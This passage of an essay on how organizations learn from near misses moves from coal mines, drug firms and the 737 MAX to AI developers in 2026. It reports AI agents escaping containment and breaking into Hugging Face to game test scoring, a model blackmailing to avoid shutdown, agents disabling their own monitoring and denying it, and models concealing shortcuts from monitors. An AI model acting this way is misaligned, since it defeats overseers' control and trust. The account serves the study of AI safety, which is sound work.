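| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

Georgetown University says that near collisions were 31% more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but these counts make the rate at Atlanta about 11% lower. The rate at Memphis stands out much more, though it is based on only five events. The researchers asked whether a high rate at Atlanta could mean that a collision is more likely there, or that its controllers are good at moving aircraft safely when they are close together. The same question applies to Memphis, and as with the close calls that Sagan collected, the count alone isn't enough to answer it.

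### How the lessons fade

Madsen was surprised that coal mines became as dangerous as before within about five years, and suggested staff turnover as one reason. About 37% of mining employees left their jobs each year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, about 40% of those present at an accident would still be there two years later, and about 10% after five years. That decline roughly matches the period over which the safety benefit disappeared, but it does not prove that turnover was the cause.

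Organizations can also forget because their priorities change. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler studied 146 drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of them had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterward, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. They then gradually went back to emphasizing innovation.

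The researchers concluded that companies alternate between safety and other goals because they cannot give full attention to both. New executives, reorganizations, pressure from investors and long periods without errors can all speed up the return to other goals. Extra care may have prevented errors during such a period, but managers may take the lack of errors as evidence that the care is no longer necessary.

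Patents and articles measure attention only indirectly, and neither directly shows how safe a company's drugs were. After withdrawing a drug, a company might also apply for fewer patents because it had less money for research. Still, the pattern fits the coal mines and what happened at NASA between the two Shuttle accidents.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX case began with a near miss from which almost nobody learned anything. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Bali for Jakarta in a nearly new MAX. A faulty sensor made it appear that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In response, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots didn't know about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manual. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they eventually switched off the motor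 MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta.

The crew reported some of the faults after landing, but did not record that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight or that they had needed to switch off the motor. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, faced the same fault and did not switch off the motor. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the first crew's omission among the factors that contributed to the crash.

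Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, identified the danger quickly. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA warned in an emergency directive that a false reading from a single sensor could push the nose down repeatedly, and told pilots to respond with an existing emergency procedure. Boeing began to redesign the software. The learning cycle had reached the stage of changing practice much faster than after most accidents.

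But the aircraft remained in service, so until the new software was ready, its safety depended on the pilots. Boeing already had evidence that they might not react in time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the session.

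In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said at a hearing in 2019 that this estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. If crashes were proportional to the share of crews who reacted wrongly, the estimate would have been 150 with a share of 10% instead of 1%.

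The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Rough arithmetic shows why this could have seemed reasonable. If 5,000 aircraft each flew for 30 years and 15 crashed, there would be one crash for every 10,000 years of aircraft operation. At that rate, if about 350 aircraft flew for six months before Boeing corrected the software, the chance of a crash would be a little under 2%.

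The record up to then suggested a much higher risk. Airlines had fewer than 300 MAX aircraft when the first one crashed, about 17 months after the model entered service. Even if 300 had been flying that whole time, they would have accumulated only 425 aircraft-years of operation. At a rate of one crash per 425 aircraft-years, the chance of another within six months would be about one in three. One crash is very little evidence about a rate, and the directive should have helped, but the difference between 2% and one in three depended largely on an assumption about how pilots would behave.

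Regulators could have checked this assumption by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms that the faulty sensor would set off. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing's tests before certification had left those alarms out.

On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The crew used the switches, as the directive required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the controls by hand and bring the nose back up. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. It allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, with software that compares readings from two sensors.

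The crew and airline had missed the warning on 28 October, but the FAA made a different mistake between the crashes. After the first crash, it recognized the danger, found the immediate cause and estimated how many more crashes the fault might produce. It then relied on an untested temporary remedy because the permanent one would take months. An organization that has correctly identified a problem can still suffer a second disaster while fixing it. When the possible damage is very large, it is safer to stop operating until the remedy works.

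### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-tested remedy for near-miss bias is to review successes as critically as failures. In one experiment that Dahlin and colleagues discuss, people improved more when they reviewed both their successes and their failures than when they reviewed only their failures. In a follow-up, any kind of review was better than none, and people who had succeeded improved most when they looked for what had gone wrong. After a flight lands safely despite an alarm, for example, an airline could ask what would have happened if the crew had responded five seconds later.

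Training can also help people recover from unfamiliar problems. Keith and Frese compared trainees whose instructors encouraged them to make errors and learn from them with trainees whose instructors tried to prevent errors. The trainees encouraged to make errors coped better with new problems. This supports the use of simulators, but this experiment and the ones on reviews measured individual performance on short tasks, and none tested whether an organization could prevent a rare disaster.

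Dahlin and colleagues warn that organizations can lose what they have learned unless they build it into their equipment or routines. Hospitals have had some success with checklists based on other hospitals' best practices. A checklist protects a lesson from staff turnover because its users do not need to remember the accident that led to it. Equipment protects lessons even better. Pilots of the redesigned MAX, for example, benefit from its comparison of two sensors even if they do not know about the crashes.

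Researchers have less evidence about how to make investigations fairer. Madsen recommended that investigators of mine accidents spend less effort on punishment and more on finding out what happened, but he had not tested the effect. The need for fairer investigations is clear enough. Perrow reported that investigators had attributed 70% to 80% of industrial accidents to operators, while a re-examination attributed only 30% to 40% to them. In several studies, people who felt safe admitting mistakes also reported more of them and learned more from them. But well-run organizations may be better both at making people feel safe and at reporting and learning from mistakes.

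Bennett and Snyder suggest testing such remedies in real organizations by comparing how performance changes after a failure in organizations that use a practice and in those that don't. If hospitals with thorough reviews improved more after a death than hospitals without them, this would be better evidence for reviews than a low death rate alone. Researchers would still have to rule out other differences between the hospitals as the cause.

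### Failures that nobody can learn from afterward

All of these studies measure learning by observing what happens after a failure. If a failure closes an organization, researchers have no later record to examine, and an industry may appear to learn simply because its most failure-prone members close. Suppose that no firm in an industry learns, that half of the firms have a 2% chance of failing each year and half have a 20% chance, and that every failure closes the firm. The average chance of failure starts at 11%. After five years, most of the dangerous firms have closed, and the average among the survivors is about 7%, more than a third lower.

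Other firms could still have learned from the ones that closed, as coal mines seem to have learned from accidents elsewhere. But those mines had hundreds of fatal accidents to learn from, and each accident left nearly all the other mines operating. None of these studies includes a failure that ended a whole industry or left no outsiders to learn from it. To prevent a first failure of that kind, organizations would have to rely on smaller failures and near misses, the events they learned least from in these studies.

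## Whether lessons from one AI model apply to the next

AI developers have plenty of small failures to learn from, but they often replace a model soon after they understand what went wrong with it. Airlines can rely on old experience because each new airliner is designed much like the last. AI developers have to rely on whatever else stays the same from one model to the next.

### What persists and what changes

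Most of an AI developer's staff, computers and monitoring software outlast any one model, and so does the basic recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. The developer can also use the same method to investigate failures in the next model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that has become standard at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers guess at the cause of a misbehavior and test the guess by experiment. They look for a remedy that also works on a test unlike the training material, then apply it to a full-scale model and watch for surprises.

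Faults also persist from one model to the next, which gives developers a chance to learn about them early. In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during several security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these actions to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already published reports of both problems in earlier models. The warnings from those models applied to later ones, but Anthropic had not managed to remove the faults.

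Models differ from their predecessors in what they can do, how they behave and what people use them for. A change in use made one of Anthropic's lessons outdated. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behavior consisted of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it was not enough for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers checked whether another part of the training had encouraged this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training.

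Nobody can list all such changes of use in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and on the tools and other software they connect it to. A customer can therefore give a familiar model new capabilities without the developer changing anything.

Monitoring can also become less useful from one model to the next, even if the monitoring software stays the same. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that had spent years learning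 to read such reasoning would find this skill less useful with either of the newer models.

### How fast the models are changing

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose a text consists of *n* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives the token that actually comes next in each place the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The loss is

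*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

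A drop in loss is too simple a measure of when a lesson expires, because loss leaves out much of what makes one model different from another. If lessons did expire after a fixed drop, one that used to stay useful for two years would now last about three and a half months. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as helpful assistants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models came to behave very differently in those years, as developers taught them to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four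 capability measures and attributed the acceleration to these reasoning models.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no break in their trends to match the recent drop in loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

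The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. If gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up. But the models of 2026 would still differ greatly from their predecessors of a few months earlier, and developers had only those months to check which of their lessons still applied.

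Ideally, developers could calculate how much of the evidence from the last model they can still use. They cannot calculate this from loss, and they may not be able to do so from capability tests either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

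### Which remedies carry over

Without such a number, developers have to test whether each remedy works on other models and in situations unlike those in the training.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly studied the effect of new situations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this training lowered it to about 1%.

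They then tried examples in which the user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These examples were much less like the test, but they lowered the rate just as far with about one twenty-eighth as much training text. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehavior. Another method was to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such training survived a later round of reinforcement learning.

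Training directly on cases like the blackmail test did not reduce misbehavior on the separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Training on the test had made it less useful as a warning, because a developer that looked only at the test would have thought the problem solved.

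Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This sounds much less hopeful than the May results but is compatible with them, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that had worked best after many attempts, while Lindsey described how such training often turns out.

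Small differences can decide whether a remedy carries over to another model. The advice examples worked well only because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no remedy. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. For now, developers usually have to try a remedy to find out whether it works, and they need a test kept separate from the training.

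There is less evidence about whether a remedy that works on one model will work on another. Anthropic has used the new methods on every model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it changed other parts of the training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues also say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods perform as models grow.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had designed them for.

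Three steps of that size would lead to a model about a hundred times larger. If nine out of ten remedies survived each step, about 73% would survive all three. Developers can improve on this by retesting after each step and replacing the remedies that failed, but not when the next step is one they have to get right on the first attempt. Models also differ in ways other than size.

### Models that recognize a test

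An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and then the results no longer show what it would do in ordinary use. Engineers testing an aircraft wing do not have this problem, because the wing does not bend less when they measure it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It was running a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the live internet and had its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

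In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which reports what happened when it replayed the scenario many times with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. If the model believed this, the result counts against the excuse that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so, as with Claude 4, good answers in conversation did not ensure that the model would act well.

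The institute also ran the scenario on newer Claude models. They attacked less, but they more often said that they were in a test. They may have become safer, or they may only have become better at recognizing tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both attack in 40% of the runs they take to be real and in none of those they take to be tests. If the older model takes 20% of the runs for tests and the newer one 80%, the older model will attack in 32% of all runs and the newer one in 8%. The attack rate has fallen by three quarters, but the newer model is just as likely to attack in a situation it takes to be real.

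Evaluators could compare only the runs in which neither model mentioned being tested. That would help, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity instead of its words, and Anthropic already uses some of them in its monitoring. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

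Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An artificial test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as less.

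In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two groups apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model will mistake an alignment test for ordinary work. The study does not show that models can distinguish a test from real use, where odd and tempting situations also occur, or that they behave differently when they notice a test.

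Developers can also damage their evidence by training on it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as earning a reward without properly doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed a larger share of the shortcuts after the penalty.

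Google did not take the 61% fall as proof that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The result shows that penalizing a warning sign can suppress the sign more than the behavior. It does not show that the model planned to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever scores well, and reasoning that left out the shortcut scored better. Google must have had another way to find the unmentioned shortcuts, or it could not have counted them. A developer without such a check would have seen only the 61% improvement and might have applied the same penalty to its next model.

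Even after NASA's managers had got used to damaged O-rings, anyone who looked could still see the damage. In the Google case, the attempted fix removed some of the evidence.

### What cheap trials can teach

AI developers also have an advantage that no airline or nuclear operator has had: they can run millions of trials that each take little computing, and replay them exactly or with one change. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, each attempt at a remedy took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, so a thousand such chips could make 48,000 attempts a day. By comparison, Madsen and Desai's study of rocket failures covered about 4,600 launches.

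Replays also avoid a problem with most accident research, which is that nobody can assign accidents at random. AI researchers can run the same scenario a thousand times with a warning and a thousand times without it. When the UK AI Security Institute told Mythos 5 that its target was real, it reran a scenario with one thing changed, which investigators of the TWA crash near Dulles could not do.

With enough trials, developers can find rare failures. By the rule of three, three million independent sessions would very probably reveal a fault that appears in one session out of a million. Developers can then reproduce the fault, try hundreds of remedies, and check each one on other models. The model will soon be obsolete, but that hardly matters for this purpose because the company can test its successor on the whole collection of past failures within days. These tests partly substitute for the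 design stability that airliners have, because they show which lessons still apply, but they cannot reveal the successor's new faults.

Automation makes this even faster. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise remedies for the same ten failures, and the best AI methods did better. The researchers might have improved with more time, but a company that releases a model every few months may not have much more to give them.

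This advantage is greatest for failures that developers can recognize, reproduce and score. These include deception in a standard test, flattery, jailbreaks and many of the ways agents exceed their instructions. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests for them already existed. They cite the argument that automated research becomes dangerous where success is hard to judge, because people may approve a remedy that does not work. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" even with the new tests and auditing tools.

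Running many trials helps much less with a failure that depends on circumstances nobody has thought to include. Three million sessions in which a model has no chance to copy itself to an outside computer reveal little about what it would do if it had one. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that good behavior under one set of tools, incentives and monitoring may not continue under another. More trials under the first set would not show whether it does, because none of them would include the new conditions.

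Developers can safely study irreversibly harmful failures only in simulations, which a model may recognize. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency like blackmail to be catastrophic. Researchers could therefore study such tendencies safely, but they learned only how well the remedies worked on models that limited.

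## What AI developers did with their warnings in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed agents breaking their restrictions in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time, the company still had the records and enough time to make changes. The case is therefore a good test of how well a leading developer used warnings that had done it little harm.

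The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software weaknesses. In its technical report, OpenAI says it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or the open internet. An experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

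In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

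### Three warnings and a break-in

Agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another in mid-May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, the two behaviors that later made the break-in possible. But on 5 July, almost six weeks later, the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled security incidents. The team may not have reported what it saw, or the people it told may not have understood why it mattered. Either way, the result was similar to the 1962 missile test at Vandenberg, when no single office knew enough to recognize the danger.

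On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using the message board and reaching other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary, but they misjudged how serious the problem was. The agents had gained administrator control of an internal service the day before, and responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

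The agents used that service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders acted quickly this time, and within a day of the alert they had taken the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and begun closing the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI told the software's maker about one of the weaknesses on 6 July and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. About a day later agents had internet access again, and they soon had a new message board.

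OpenAI had treated the July outage as a security flaw in one piece of software, much as NORAD had treated its false alarm of November 1979 as a problem with test data. Each repair fixed the known cause, but the same kind of failure happened again in a different way. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but not what the models had learned. The agents that set up the new message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use.

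OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was happening. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its software. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems and set off another alert, and on 20 July the company connected this attack to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces that pointed to OpenAI, so they would probably soon have made the connection themselves.

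OpenAI discovered other warnings only later, when it reviewed millions of records. During one training run, the experimental model had increasingly probed the limits of its environment. Serious cases of unauthorized communication had also risen sharply. Some of this behavior had earned rewards, so training had taught the model to do more of it. OpenAI had automated monitors that read what models write while they reason, but it had not used them on these evaluations. It said in August that it had concentrated them where it thought the risk was highest, on its main training runs and on models its own staff were using.

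### Allowing for hindsight

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." In a shorter account for the public released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that the signals "should have triggered an earlier response." By writing "should," OpenAI admitted that staff had made a mistake, not only that an earlier response had been possible. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

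Any judgment of the on-call staff should make some allowance for hindsight. They did not know that the agents would attack another company two weeks later, and agents cheat on tests often enough that cheating alone would not have seemed alarming. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

But they could see that something was wrong without predicting the break-in. OpenAI had designed the evaluation so that agents could not communicate, and responders had found them communicating. As with the first eroded O-ring on the Shuttle, something the design ruled out was happening, which cast doubt on the isolation that was supposed to make the test safe.

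Stopping the evaluation would also have caused little delay. Suppose it would have delayed work by one day, and that missing a real break-in delays work by fourteen, about as long as OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Stopping then saves time on average whenever the chance of a break-in is above one in fourteen, or about 7%. Staff could have stopped twelve harmless evaluations for every dangerous one and still saved time. This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision.

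But stopping the tests earlier might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused them on 5 July, and the agents got out again about a day after testing resumed. To do better, staff would have had to ask why so many separate agents knew the same way out. Asking this would probably have led them to the message board, and then to the training runs in which the model had learned to use it.

### Who investigated what

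Outside investigators rarely get to examine an AI company's failure while the company is still responding to it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. When they pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

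OpenAI's report emphasizes the agents' search for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers. The agents mistakenly believed that the scoring system would also check how they got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this check, which OpenAI had never installed. Hiding the answer keys better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

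But the investigation covered the agents much more thoroughly than the company. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its systems. The outside investigators therefore did not examine why the May observations led to no action or why on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI was still reviewing those decisions when it published its report. By comparison, the presidential commission on Challenger learned a great deal by questioning the people who had decided to launch.

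OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the METR report before publication. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. The Decoder reports that METR had already urged AI companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

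### What OpenAI changed in August

The most important change may be to the burden of proof. In June, OpenAI staff needed a reason to stop an evaluation. Now, when the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. NASA, by contrast, put the burden of proof on the engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing. The new rule depends on how OpenAI grades alerts, though. Even under this rule, the outcome could have been the same if the monitors had graded the alert of 27 June as moderate.

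OpenAI also required its monitors to cover all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It told its teams to separate risky work from the internet at two levels, so that a single failure would not let an agent out. It also began defining which behaviors staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules on dangerous capabilities.

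These changes address each of the failures before July. Wider monitoring should help with detection, and the reporting rules are meant to prevent another case like the one in late May. OpenAI lost valuable research time to the two-week pause and the hold on the largest training run, but staff had a chance to put some of these changes in place before continuing.

There is less evidence that the changes work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior, so they were almost certain to do well on it. They might do much worse on an attack that looked different.

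In another experiment, OpenAI gave agents the same instructions and software that it uses in its products, and their tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold. If this easy remedy had been in place in July, about seven agents might have joined the attack instead of 700. But seven might still have been enough to cause serious trouble, because an agent that found a way out could share it with all the others.

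### Newly disclosed failures and repeated ones

Most of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in the autumn of 2026 had happened months earlier, so the number of disclosures did not necessarily mean that its agents were getting worse. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that it was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), and most of them dated from May or June.

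Cases from May and June can't show that the August reforms failed, because they happened before the reforms. A company that starts looking harder can also find more failures even while its models improve. In a hypothetical example, agents misbehave 20 times in spring and the company finds a quarter of the cases, so it reports five. In autumn they misbehave 8 times and the company finds three quarters, so it reports six, although the true number has fallen by more than half. To measure progress, outsiders need to know when each failure happened and how closely the company was looking at the time.

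The failure recurred on 20 September, four weeks after OpenAI had described its improved isolation, when an internal research model gained limited access to the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that the model found a gap in the restrictions and that the system for stopping it failed. Either the promised second level of protection was not yet in place for this model, or it did not cover the gap.

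OpenAI had still not learned to keep a model contained, but it responded to the warning much better than in June, when staff let a single evaluation continue after finding agents where they were not supposed to be. This time the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, even though the model's access had been limited.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected properties at each new level of ability. This is a real difficulty, and it leaves developers with the weakest argument for continuing when they take a large step,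 which is when they most need a strong one.

On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI acted on this warning before any customer had used the model.

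A failed test is also better evidence than a passed one, because a model that recognizes a test has little reason to behave worse than it otherwise would. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI had removed the cause of the bad results or only the results themselves without tests that played no part in the model's training.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

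These cases may be more worrying than the September escape, even if they did less damage. Most of the August reforms rely on monitoring, and an agent that can weaken its monitor can remove the evidence of whatever it does next. The persistence that OpenAI suggested as a cause also contributed to the July break-in. Still, OpenAI was right to leave the question open, whereas NORAD's commander in 1980 ruled out a repetition before he knew the cause.

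The October cases also test the September guidelines. If a safety case includes investigating incidents, an incident that nobody can explain should weaken the case for continuing. A developer that recorded such an incident in its safety documents and then carried on as planned would repeat the mistake Thiokol and NASA made with the O-rings.

By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had separate safeguards for research, for use by its own staff and for public release, with a review before a model moved from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model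 has reached the internet.

The automatic stop may matter more than the 35 seconds, because the new system doesn't wait for a human decision when a model reaches the internet. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, monitors could take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and staff could take another 30 minutes to assess it. The 35 seconds is about 1% of that hour.

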